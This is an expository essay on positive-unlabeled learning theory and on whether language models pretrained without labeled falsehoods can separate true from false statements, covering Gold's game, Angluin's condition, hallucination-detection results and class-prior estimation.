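# Positive-unlabeled learning theory and whether pretrained language models can separate true from false

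## The question, and what counts as a positive or negative example

A large language model is a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer adjusts it until it predicts each next piece of text well from the pieces before, using a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which further training teaches to follow instructions and answer questions. Models at every stage produce some hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing a research paper of the same name, attributes part of the problem to the pretraining data. Statements in the corpus are not labeled true or false, so the model gets "only positive examples of fluent language", which OpenAI says makes it "doubly hard" to tell valid statements from invalid ones.

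Whether a text is a positive example depends on the property in question, and here there are at least three candidates: being written, being fluent and being true. A text can easily have some of these properties without the others. "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is fluent and many people have written it, but it is false. "48,319 is an odd number" is fluent and true, and quite possibly nobody had written it before. A garbled forum post may be true without being fluent. A text's presence in the corpus guarantees only that a person or program wrote it.

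OpenAI's phrase refers to fluent language, but readers have applied it to truth. InfoQ (2025), reporting on the research, said that models cannot tell incorrect statements from facts because they are trained only on positive examples. Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, accused the company itself of confusing the production of fluent language with the production of valid statements. He compared a language model to a 3D printer, which can make a finely detailed object but cannot judge whether the object is fit for its purpose. His complaint about the wording is fair, but the printer comparison is weaker because it assumes the point in dispute, that learning to predict text does not also teach a model to separate true statements from false ones.

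The choice of class also changes the learning problem. If the corpus is a collection of true statements, a learner has positive examples of truth and no negative ones. If it is a collection of things people wrote, some true and some false, the learner has no marked examples of either kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, uses the first case in its proofs, assuming that the training distribution gives errors a probability of zero, though it acknowledges that a real corpus "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The paper aims to show that a model will make mistakes even after training on perfect data, and the assumption does little to weaken that argument because errors in the data should only add mistakes. The assumption matters more when the question is whether a model can learn to separate true from false, because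 a corpus with falsehoods in it contains negative examples, whether or not they are marked.

### Classes, labels and distributions

Binary classification means sorting things into two classes. In the usual set-up, as Bekker and Davis (2020) describe it in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a learning program receives training examples that each pair a list of attributes, x, with a class, y, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. From these it builds a classifier, a rule that predicts y for new cases. Bekker and Davis give the example of four patients, listed with their ages, symptoms and family history. Two have a disease, and the ordinary training table shows every patient's diagnosis. A second version shows only the 63-year-old's diagnosis. The 34-year-old also has the disease, but her row, like those of the two healthy patients, has a question mark in place of the class.

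The class is a fact about the patient, and the label is someone's record of that fact. Statements, likewise, are true or false whether or not anyone has labeled them. When truth is the class of interest, a positive example is a statement known to be true, a negative example is one known to be false, and an unlabeled example may be either. In practice, negative examples are often missing. Bekker and Davis give the example of knowledge bases, large databases that typically list only facts. A claim absent from one may be false, or it may be true but not yet recorded.

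Pretraining is a different kind of task, because nobody supplies a y. Statisticians call it density estimation. They picture the corpus as a sample from some probability distribution p over texts, and training fits a second distribution, p̂, to that sample. The model splits a text x into n tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes

p̂(x) = p̂(x₁) · p̂(x₂ | x₁) · … · p̂(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

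Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the sum of −log p̂(x) over the corpus. This formula has no term for whether x is true. Suppose nine in ten sentences that name Australia's capital name Canberra, and the tenth names Sydney. If nothing else in the surrounding text distinguishes the cases, the best-fitting model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. If the proportions were reversed, the probabilities would be too, but the capital would still be Canberra. The later version of the research, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its diagram of the training process labels next-word prediction "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness".

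The last idea the argument needs is identifiability. Something is identifiable when the distribution of the data fixes it, so that no two different answers would produce the same data, however much of it there is. Take a file of statements in which an annotator has written "true" beside one statement in five and nothing beside the others. Two hypotheses about it are:

- A: 20% of the statements are true, and the annotator marked all of them.
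- B: 40% of the statements are true, and the annotator marked half of them.

A and B predict the same file, since 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 × 0.5. If the marks fall on the same kinds of statement under both, no file can distinguish them, however long it is. Bekker and Davis attribute the difficulty to the fact that an unlabeled example may be either negative or a positive that the labeling process did not select. To resolve this ambiguity, a learner has to assume something about how the labeling works, how the classes are distributed in the data, or both.

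This is a separate problem from not having enough facts. If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, labeling other statements true or false will not reveal it. The lower bounds that Kalai and colleagues proved on a base model's errors concern such gaps. OpenAI made the same point with pet photographs. A program trained on millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog" learns to sort them, but one trained on photographs labeled with each pet's birthday will keep making errors, however advanced it is.

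### Three senses of "separate true from false"

People who ask whether a model can separate true from false may mean any of three tests, and a model can pass one while failing another.

One sense is separation by probability, in which the model gives true statements higher probability than false ones. Kalai and colleagues rely on this sense when they write that any language model implicitly answers the question "Is this response valid?" for each text it might produce. They turn the model into a classifier by counting any text with a probability above 1/|E| as valid and the rest as errors, where |E| is the number of possible erroneous texts. But raw probability also reflects length and familiar wording, so a short, common falsehood can easily have a higher probability than a long, obscure truth. It is fairer to compare answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues,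 2025) does this by pairing every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one and computing K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A K of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The score can be the answer's probability or any other quantity computed from the model.

Another test is whether a labeled probe can separate true statements from false ones. As a model processes a statement, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from these numbers. To test for truth, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false, records the activations for each, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information from which truth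 can be predicted. But the researcher has given the probe labeled negative examples, which the model never got in pretraining. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that anything in the model marks it as truth.

The hardest test is to separate true from false using the model's activations, without true/false labels at any stage. Activations also carry information about topic, tone and what most people believe, so the method needs another way to pick out truth and to work out which of its two groups is the true one. Researchers now study this problem as unsupervised elicitation. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes practical obstacles. Some methods assume a balanced mixture of the two classes, but nobody can check the balance without labels, and in a task like spotting malicious code most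 examples will probably be harmless. Some questions may also be too hard or too vague for the model, and a good method would assign low confidence to its answers there.

A case from Gekhman and colleagues shows the tests disagreeing over one statement, that Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, which company produces the B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Their scores for six candidate answers were:

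| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

The statement fails badly when answers are scored by probability. The model gives BMW by far the highest probability, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. The probe ranks the two correct answers highest, which raises K from 3/8 to 1. Asking the model whether each answer was right did not cleanly separate right from wrong, since "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" both scored 0.980. The probe succeeds only at ranking, because a cut-off at one half would have rejected all six answers. The case does not test separation without labels, since the researchers trained the probe on answers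 they had already labeled correct or incorrect. It also isn't evidence about pretraining alone, because this version of Gemma had been instruction-trained.

### The argument from missing negatives

With these terms in place, the case against pretraining fits in three premises.

1. Pretraining text carries no labels of falsehood.
2. Without labeled negatives, the boundary of a class is not identifiable.
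3. Training cannot produce a distinction that the data do not identify.

Therefore pretraining alone cannot separate true from false.

The first premise is about the format of the data. A corpus contains statements that other sentences are false, in fact-checks and corrections for example, but training uses these statements only as more text to predict, not as labels for the sentences they refer to.

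Most of the support for the second premise comes from learning theory. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) credits Natarajan (1987) with proving that even a class as simple as half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone, because points from one side of a line never show how far that side extends. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues prove a related result about detecting hallucinations in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). They imagine a countable list of possible "worlds", each of which determines which statements are true. A detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time and must eventually judge correctly whether a language model's outputs all belong to that world. They prove that it can do so exactly when true statements alone would eventually identify the actual world, a condition that few lists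 meet. If the detector also receives false statements labeled as false, it can succeed for every countable list.

Karbasi and colleagues offer the positive-only case as a model of pretraining, which commits them to reading "positive" as "true". They set aside errors in the corpus so that their negative result does not depend on bad data. Their detector is an abstract procedure that must work for any world on the list, which is a demanding requirement. Children seem to manage something similar. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) points out that infants learn their mother tongue almost solely from correct sentences and come to speak it nearly flawlessly. Being grammatical is different from being true, but the example suggests that the second premise should be qualified to account for what the learner brings to the data.

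The third premise rests on imagining two worlds that differ in which statements are true but in which people write exactly the same corpus. The same training run on that corpus produces the same model in both worlds, so the way the model separates true from false must be wrong in at least one of them. No training method can therefore be right in every world. A method could still be right in the actual world if its built-in biases happen to suit that world, and a defender of the premise has to explain why that would be luck.

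The premises bear most directly on the claim that true and false can't be separated without labels. To extend that claim to probes trained on labeled examples after pretraining, a defender must hold that the activations contain no information about truth that such a probe could use.

Yet probes do separate true statements from false ones on some tests. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) rechecked probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained on two Llama-2 models. On two tests with unfamiliar kinds of statement, the probes were right 96 to 99% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the wording was right about 50% of the time. The probes did poorly on two other tests of the same sort.

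## What can be learned from positive examples alone

The second premise, that the boundary of a class can't be identified without labeled negatives, goes back to a game that E. Mark Gold published in 1967 to model how someone learns a language from examples. He treated a language as a set of strings, but his reasoning works for sets of anything, including numbers and true statements. The results are more mixed than the premise suggests, because some collections of sets are impossible to learn from positive examples, while others, including infinite ones, are easy. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, stresses that learnability depends only on how the candidate sets relate to one another, not on how complex each one is.

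### Gold's game

An adversary and a learner both know a list of candidate sets. The adversary secretly picks one as the target and shows the learner its members one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat members, but must eventually show every member. After each example, the learner guesses a candidate. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes, though it need not know when it has reached that point. The list of candidates is *identifiable in the limit* if a single learner succeeds on every target in it, however the adversary presents the examples.

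Suppose the candidates are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all natural numbers. The learner could guess {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far. This works for every finite target, but if the target is all the natural numbers, the learner never stops revising its guess. If it instead switches to "all natural numbers" after seeing a million different numbers, it fails when the target is {1, …, 2,000,000}, because no later example will contradict the larger guess.

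Johnson's version of the proof shows that every other strategy fails too. The adversary shows 1 over and over until the learner guesses {1}, then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then moves on to 3, and so on. If at some stage the learner never guesses the set of numbers shown so far, it fails on that finite set. Otherwise, the adversary eventually shows every natural number while the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so the learner fails on the set of all natural numbers.

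The proof assumes nothing about the learner's memory, computing power or built-in preferences. Johnson uses this to argue against the philosopher Jesse Prinz's suggestion that children could treat the absence of a kind of sentence as evidence against it. Absence is poor evidence in Gold's game because the adversary can hold back any member of the language for an arbitrarily long time.

The problem becomes easy if the set of all natural numbers is removed from the candidates, because guessing every number up to the largest one seen then always works. But Gold showed that no collection containing every finite set and at least one infinite set can be identified from positive examples, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) recount in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography,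 learning from positive examples alone fails even for the regular languages, one of the simplest families in computer science.

Labeled negatives solve the problem. Suppose the adversary must go through all the natural numbers and label each one "in" or "out". The learner guesses "all natural numbers" until it sees a number labeled "out", and from then on it guesses {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number labeled "in" so far. If the target is finite, the adversary must eventually label a number "out", and a single such label rules out the infinite set.

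A similar method works for any list of candidates, as long as the learner can check what each one contains. The learner guesses the first candidate that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the target on some item, and the learner rules it out when that item arrives with its label. If the learner sees only positive examples, it never rules out a candidate that contains the whole target plus something extra.

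This failure differs slightly from the one in the second premise. There, "not identifiable" meant that two different answers would produce the same data, however much of it there was. In Gold's game, a complete list of the target's members determines the answer, but the learner fails because it has to settle on a guess after finitely many examples.

### Guarding against a guess that is too large

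In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a collection is identifiable from positive examples. Every candidate L must have a "tell-tale", a finite set T of its members such that no other candidate containing T is a subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risking a guess that is too large. If the target is a different candidate, it has a member outside L, which will eventually appear and show that the guess was wrong.

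In the number example, {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}, because every candidate containing n also contains all the smaller numbers. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member, m, and the candidate {1, …, m} contains that set but no number above m.

Candidates can be learned from positive examples even when some contain others. Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The even numbers contain the multiples of 4, which contain the multiples of 8, and so on without end. The learner still succeeds by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. The tell-tale for the multiples of i is {i}, since any candidate that contains i contains every multiple of i.

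Lange and colleagues show that a computer program can identify some collections only if it sometimes guesses a candidate that is too large. Such a program cannot follow the simple policy that Angluin's condition might suggest, which is to always guess the smallest candidate that fits the examples. No example can contradict a guess that is too large, so the program keeps computing more of the tell-tale for its current guess and drops the guess if the tell-tale includes members that have not appeared.

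### Learning most of a class

Gold's learner must identify the target exactly. Most learning theory since the 1980s requires only that, given enough random examples, the learner will with high probability produce a classifier with a low error rate. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes a version with positive examples only, which Natarajan (1987) studied. The learner receives random members of the class and no information about where the negatives lie, but its errors count over the whole population, negatives included. The number of examples it needs may depend on the required accuracy, but not on the target or the population.

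Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes can be learned from positive examples alone. For example, the healthy combinations of two blood measurements form such a rectangle if each measurement has an upper and a lower limit. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all its examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner never accepts a negative and can only miss positives near the four edges.

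The learner picks the smallest rectangle that contains all its positive examples. To bound its error, we draw a strip along each inside edge of the true rectangle, wide enough to hold ε/4 of the positives. If every strip contains at least one example, the learner misses at most a share ε of the positives. The chance that n examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, so the chance that the learner misses more than ε is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ⁿ. For ε = 5%, 349 examples bring this chance below 5%. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) calls this rule the closure algorithm and notes that negative examples don't affect its output, even when they are available.

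The same rule works on Gold's number example. The learner guesses {1, …, m}, where m is the largest number in its sample. With 59 random examples, it has at least a 95% chance of classifying at least 95% of the population correctly, even if the target is all the natural numbers. Every learner fails on this collection in Gold's game, but the collection becomes easy to learn if a few mistakes are allowed.

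Half-planes stay out of reach even with this tolerance. A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Suppose that all the cases lie on a circle, and compare two situations:

- The whole circle is positive, and the cases are spread evenly around it.
- The line just touches the circle at a point x and leaves only x outside the class. Half of all cases are at x, and the rest are spread evenly around the circle.

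The positive examples look the same in both situations, because they are spread evenly around the circle. To do well in the first situation, the learner must accept nearly every point. But then, for nearly every choice of x, it will also accept x and be wrong about half of all cases in the second situation. More data does not help, because two different answers produce the same data. The second premise describes this failure.

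A class is learnable from positive examples alone exactly when the sets formed by intersecting finitely many of its members have a finite VC dimension, a rule that Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, credit to Gereb-Graus (1989). The VC dimension of a collection of sets is the largest number of points that its members can divide in every possible way. Rectangles are learnable because their intersections are also rectangles, which have a VC dimension of 4. Half-planes are not learnable because their intersections include convex polygons, which can pick out any selection from any number of points on a circle and so have an infinite VC dimension.

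That rule applies to learners that may output any set. Natarajan's theorem covers learners that must output a member of the original collection and never accept a negative. He conjectured that his condition would still apply if the learner could both accept negatives and reject positives, but Ben-David and colleagues disproved this. For example, a learner can succeed without his condition when each set in the collection contains 0 and one other number. A learner that has seen only 0 can't answer {0}, which isn't in the collection, but it can choose the second number at random from a long list. Whatever the population's distribution, the chosen number will rarely be common enough to cause much error.

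Half-planes can become learnable when the learner has more than positive examples. Lee and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable if the learner also has a suitable reference sample of unlabeled cases. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose points and ask whether each is positive. Each "no" gives the learner a labeled negative. These questions make half-planes learnable without any false positives.

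Some classes remain unlearnable even when the learner can ask questions. Hanneke and colleagues consider an infinite domain in which the target is either everything or everything except one item. A "yes" about one item gives the learner almost no information about the others, so the learner would have to check them one by one. With half-planes, an answer about one point limits where the line can be, which gives information about many other points.

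### Detecting hallucinations

Karbasi and colleagues based their detection game on Gold's. The target set contains the statements that are true in the actual world, and G is the set of statements that the language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any false statement. The detector sees true statements and, at each step, may also check whether finitely many statements of its choice are in G. It *detects hallucinations in the limit* if its guesses about whether the model hallucinates are correct from some point on, for every world on the list, every order of presentation and every possible G.

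The proof that detection is possible exactly when identification is has two directions. In one, which is fairly direct, a learner that identifies the world is used to build a detector. At each step, the detector checks more of a list of all possible statements against the learner's current guess, and reports a hallucination if it finds one that is in G but false according to that guess. Suppose each possible target is the set of multiples of some number, and the actual target is the even numbers. Once 2 has appeared, the learner's guess is correct and stays correct. From then on, if G is the multiples of 3, the detector finds 3, which is not even, and reports a hallucination. If G is the multiples of 4, it reports none, because every multiple of 4 is even.

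The other direction turns a detector into a learner by treating each candidate world as a language model. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack an example it has already seen. It runs the detector on the rest and guesses the earliest one that the detector does not flag. If the target is the even numbers, the learner discards the multiples of 3 and of 4 when 2 appears. The multiples of 1, which are all the natural numbers, fit every example, but the detector eventually flags them because they contain odd numbers, leaving only the multiples of 2. In general, the examples eliminate every candidate that is missing part of the target, and the detector eliminates those that contain the whole target plus something else. Only finitely many candidates come before the right one, so the guess eventually settles on it.

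With labeled negatives, detection is possible for every countable collection, and the proof is much shorter. The detector receives every possible statement with a label of true or false, and reports a hallucination as soon as it finds a statement labeled false that is in G. If the model has a false output, the detector will eventually receive that output with its label.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback, but the support is thin because their detector never generalizes from one false statement to another. It depends on someone labeling one of the particular falsehoods that the model produces, and nobody can label every statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a reliable detector would need, which a developer would want to know.

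The negative result is also limited, because it relies on worlds in which the truths of one are a proper subset of the truths of another. Suppose every statement has a denial, and exactly one of the two is true in each world. Then no such subsets exist, because a world without the truth "4 is in the set" has the truth "4 is not in the set". Angluin's condition therefore holds automatically, and by the equivalence theorem detection is possible from true statements alone, since each true denial gives the same information as a negative label.

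This works only if the detector can identify which statement denies which, and if every true denial eventually appears. Ordinary text leaves out most true denials, such as all the dates on which a person was not born. Even so, the number of negative labels matters less here than whether the text supplies the same information in another form.

### Producing true statements without knowing all of them

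A language model has to produce statements, which can be much easier than identifying the set of all true ones. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) used Gold's setting but required the learner only to output members of the target set that it had not yet seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved, as Karbasi and colleagues recount, that some algorithm eventually does this without error for every countable collection of infinite sets, using only positive examples.

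For example, suppose the candidates are the set of all whole numbers from 0 up, the set from −1 up, the set from −2 up and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative. Gold's argument applies again, so no learner can identify the target. But a generator that always outputs a number one larger than any it has seen is never wrong, whichever candidate is the target.

Once 0 has appeared, as it must, that generator produces only positive numbers, though the target may contain infinitely many negative ones. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas call the missing property breadth. A generator has breadth if its possible outputs eventually include every unseen member of the target. To achieve breadth without error in the number example, the generator would have to find out where the target stops, which no learner can do. Kalavasis and colleagues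 prove that, for most collections, a large class of language models that includes next-token predictors cannot achieve breadth without error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had noticed this tension in their own algorithm, which starts with breadth and some invalid outputs, then loses breadth as it sees more examples. With negative examples, a generator can achieve breadth without error for any countable collection.

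Even without negative examples, then, a model could in principle learn to say only true things by keeping to a limited set of them, without learning the boundary between true and false. But people want language models to answer questions about obscure people and minor events, which requires a wide range of true statements.

More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. Raman and Raman (2025), in *Generation from Noisy Examples*, allow the training data to include some strings outside the target, which is closer to a real corpus. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, replace all-or-nothing breadth with a measure of density. Less is known about detection. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when some negative labels are wrong, and whether a detector could achieve the more modest goal of telling when the density of hallucinations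 exceeds some threshold.

### Why an accurate probe is no counterexample

A probe can sort true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy without contradicting these theorems, because its training set includes labeled negatives. Even a 95% accurate classifier trained on positives alone would not contradict them, because Gold's game and the detection game use a very different standard of success.

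The learner must succeed in every world on the list, however implausible, and for every order of presentation. There is no prior, meaning no initial judgment that some worlds are more probable than others. In Gold's number example, a learner that was 99% sure the target was finite could guess all the numbers up to the largest seen and expect to succeed 99% of the time, but it would still fail by Gold's criterion. Random examples alone do not remove the difficulty, since Karbasi and colleagues say that their results also hold for data drawn at random.

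The detection game also allows no errors in the long run. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible outputs, all of them true, and a probe wrongly rejects 5% of true statements. The probe will flag about 50 of the outputs, so a detector that relied on it would report that a truthful model hallucinates. The probe fails this standard, though it might still be very helpful to someone checking a draft.

The games are otherwise lenient, with no limit on computing power and no deadline. Johnson shows how much the lack of a deadline matters. If the learner had to settle within a fixed number of examples, it could fail with only two candidates, because the adversary could keep showing a member that they share until the examples ran out. He concludes that Gold's theorem reveals little about how children learn. He compares it to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic,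 which causes no trouble for the calculators people use.

The comparison fits Gold's theorem better than it fits the half-plane result, which rules out success even when the learner is allowed some errors. The half-plane result does need an unfavorable population, with half of all cases at a single point that the positive examples never reveal. Plausible falsehoods may be a little like that point, because people ask about them often, they closely resemble true statements, and a learner that has seen only truths may have no reason to reject them.

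## What unlabeled examples add

The half-plane learner fails because its positive examples include none of the many cases at x. A sample of unlabeled cases would include them. If half of a few hundred unlabeled cases lie at x and none of a few hundred positive examples do, then x is almost certainly outside the class. By comparing the two samples, the learner can identify a negative example that nobody has labeled.

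A theorem from 2002, which *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates, turns this comparison into a general rule. Among the sets in the collection that contain every positive example, the learner picks the one that contains the fewest unlabeled examples. This works for every collection whose VC dimension, d, is finite, including half-planes, for which d is 3. To get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of examples of each kind proportional to

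(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that, in a harder version of the problem, no number of positive examples can make up for having too few unlabeled ones, or vice versa.

The second premise, that a boundary cannot be identified without labeled negatives, is therefore too strong. But the 2002 theorem assumes a lot: some set in the collection must separate the classes perfectly, the positive examples must be a random sample of all positives, and the unlabeled examples must be a random sample of the population. Much of positive-unlabeled (PU) learning theory is about what a learner can still do when one of these assumptions fails.

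### The population as a mixture

Take diabetes as the class of interest, since many cases go undiagnosed. Let f be the distribution of features x, such as age and symptoms, over all patients. Let f₊ be the distribution among diabetics and f₋ the distribution among everyone else. Then

f(x) = α f₊(x) + (1 − α) f₋(x),

where α is the *class prior*, the share of patients who have diabetes. Medical records label some of the diabetics and nobody else. The *label frequency*, c, is the share of diabetics who have a diagnosis. The *propensity score*, e(x), is the probability that a diabetic with features x has a diagnosis, and c is its average over all diabetics.

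Suppose α is 0.3 and c is 0.5. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have diabetes and 150 of those have a diagnosis. The other 850 patients, including 150 with diabetes, are unlabeled. Counting the diagnoses gives the product αc = 0.15, but not α or c separately.

### Ranking without the label frequency

The simplest assumption about labeling is that every diabetic has the same chance of a diagnosis, whatever their features, so that e(x) = c everywhere. Researchers call this "selected completely at random". Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how much follows from it. They train an ordinary classifier to tell labeled patients from unlabeled ones, so that its output estimates Pr(labeled | x). Since only positives carry labels,

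Pr(labeled | x) = Pr(positive | x) · Pr(labeled | positive, x) = c · Pr(positive | x).

Dividing the classifier's output by c therefore gives the probability that the patient has diabetes.

Suppose the classifier outputs 0.18 for one patient and 0.06 for another. If c is 0.2, their probabilities of diabetes are 0.9 and 0.3. If c is 0.4, they are 0.45 and 0.15. Either way, the first patient is three times as likely to have diabetes. So a learner that doesn't know c can still rank patients correctly, but it can't determine which of them probably have the disease. The first patient, for example, is more likely than not to have it if c is 0.2, but not if c is 0.4.

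Elkan and Noto tried the approach on a database of proteins that take part in signaling across cell membranes. They used 2,453 records from it as positives and 4,906 records from a general protein database as unlabeled examples. They had already searched the unlabeled records by hand and found 348 that belonged in the specialized database, so they could check the results. Their methods did better than the best earlier method, which penalized mistakes on labeled and unlabeled examples differently.

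### Why the class prior is not identifiable

Suppose half of all patients are over 50. Of these, 20% have a diabetes diagnosis, and none of the younger patients do. Labeling is completely at random. The records fit many values of c:

| | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-50s with diabetes | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Under-50s with diabetes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Class prior, α | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
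| Share of all patients with a diagnosis | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Every column predicts the same records. The over-50s rank above the under-50s in every column, but the best classifier depends on c. It should accept everyone over 50 if c is 0.2 and nobody if c is 1, because 80% of the over-50s are then healthy.

*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows why the same thing happens with any data set. We can take any explanation of the data and reclassify a random share of the undiagnosed diabetics as healthy. The new explanation fits equally well because the patients' features and labels have not changed. It has a smaller α and a larger c, and its "healthy" class now contains some people who look exactly like diabetics.

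Reclassifying people in the other direction can only continue until the healthy class runs out of people who look like diabetics, which puts a ceiling on α. The ceiling is the smallest value, across all groups, of a group's share of the population divided by its share of the diagnosed patients. The over-50s make up half of the population and all of the diagnosed patients, so α can be at most 0.5. It must be at least 0.1, because 10% of patients have a diagnosis.

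### Assumptions that settle the class prior

Getting a single value for α requires an assumption about how the classes overlap. Bekker and Davis order the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest.

The strongest assumption is that the classes are *separable*, meaning that no combination of features occurs in both. Patients with the same features either all have diabetes or all lack it, so the diagnosed share of any such group is either c or zero. In the example, all the over-50s must have diabetes and c must be 0.2. Data can contradict this assumption. If age were the only feature and three age groups had diagnosed shares of 20%, 10% and zero, the classes could not be separable under random labeling.

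The learner can still find c if some group is all positive. Researchers call such a group an anchor set. Its diagnosed share equals c, and no other group can have a higher share, so c is the highest share among the groups. If the shares are 20%, 10% and zero, then c is 0.2 and half of the people in the 10% group have diabetes.

*Irreducibility* is weaker still. It requires only that f₋ is not a mixture containing f₊. No group has to be purely positive, but some groups must come arbitrarily close. Suppose a blood measurement follows a bell curve centered on 0 among healthy people and on 2 among diabetics, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The ratio f₋(x)/f₊(x) is e^(2−2x), which equals 1 at x = 1 and about 0.0003 at x = 5. It approaches zero as x grows but never reaches it, so α is identifiable even though the classes overlap everywhere.

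*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that under irreducibility alone, the weaker assumption, estimates of α converge to the true value but may do so arbitrarily slowly. An anchor set guarantees that the error shrinks at a rate of about √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample.

Under all these assumptions, the learner chooses the highest value of α that the data allow. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this as choosing the explanation that makes the two classes as different as possible. If some labeled "positives" are really negatives, the learner must also assume that f₊ is not a mixture containing f₋.

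Nobody can check irreducibility without a sample of negatives, which is exactly what a PU learner lacks. It fails whenever every kind of positive has enough negative look-alikes, for instance if at least 5% of people with any given set of symptoms are healthy. Standard estimators then still return the ceiling, which Yao and colleagues show to be

α + (1 − α)β,

where β is the largest share of f₊ that f₋ contains. In the age example, suppose c is really 0.4, so that α is 0.25. A third of the healthy patients are over 50, which makes β equal to 1/3. The estimate is 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, or twice the true value. Yao and colleagues reduce this bias by moving a small group of the most positive-looking cases into the positive class before estimating. In their illustration, the error falls from 0.2 to about 0.01.

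Elkan and Noto's own method for estimating c has the same weakness. They average the classifier's outputs over labeled patients, and their proof that this average equals c assumes that each labeled patient's features make it certain that the patient is positive. The method worked well on artificial data with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives in two clusters, estimating c as 0.193 when the true value was 0.2. For the over-50s, it would give 0.2 whether c was 0.2, 0.4 or 1.

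### When labeling depends on the features

Some diabetics are more likely to be diagnosed than others. Suppose that 25% of city patients have diabetes and 80% of those have a diagnosis, while 50% of rural patients have diabetes and only 20% of those have a diagnosis. Then 20% of all city patients and 10% of all rural patients have a diagnosis on record. A learner that assumes diabetics are diagnosed at random will estimate that city patients are twice as likely as rural patients to have diabetes, when they are actually half as likely.

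In general, the records give only the product

Pr(labeled | x) = e(x) · Pr(positive | x).

Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that a learner can multiply one factor by a constant and divide the other by it, or swap the two factors, and fit the data equally well. The city records would look the same if 80% of city patients had diabetes and 25% of those had a diagnosis.

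The ranking is still correct under one kind of biased labeling. Bekker and Davis describe an assumption called the probabilistic gap, under which positives that look less like negatives are more likely to be labeled. This is plausible for diseases with obvious symptoms. The probability that a patient has the disease and the probability that such a case is labeled then rise and fall together, so their product ranks patients correctly, though it is no longer proportional to the probability of disease.

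Otherwise, the learner needs outside knowledge about the labeling. Weng and Engelhard tested this on 4,000 simulated patients with four features. Two features determined whether a patient would ever develop a condition, and the other two determined how soon it would be diagnosed. Half the patients had the condition, but in half of those cases the study ended before the diagnosis.

Methods that assumed random labeling did much worse than the best alternatives. One alternative models the condition and the labeling together. It performed almost as well as a classifier trained on the true classes when its labeling model could use only the two features that affected diagnosis, but it failed completely when the labeling model could use all four features. The patients and their labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came from knowing which features affected diagnosis.

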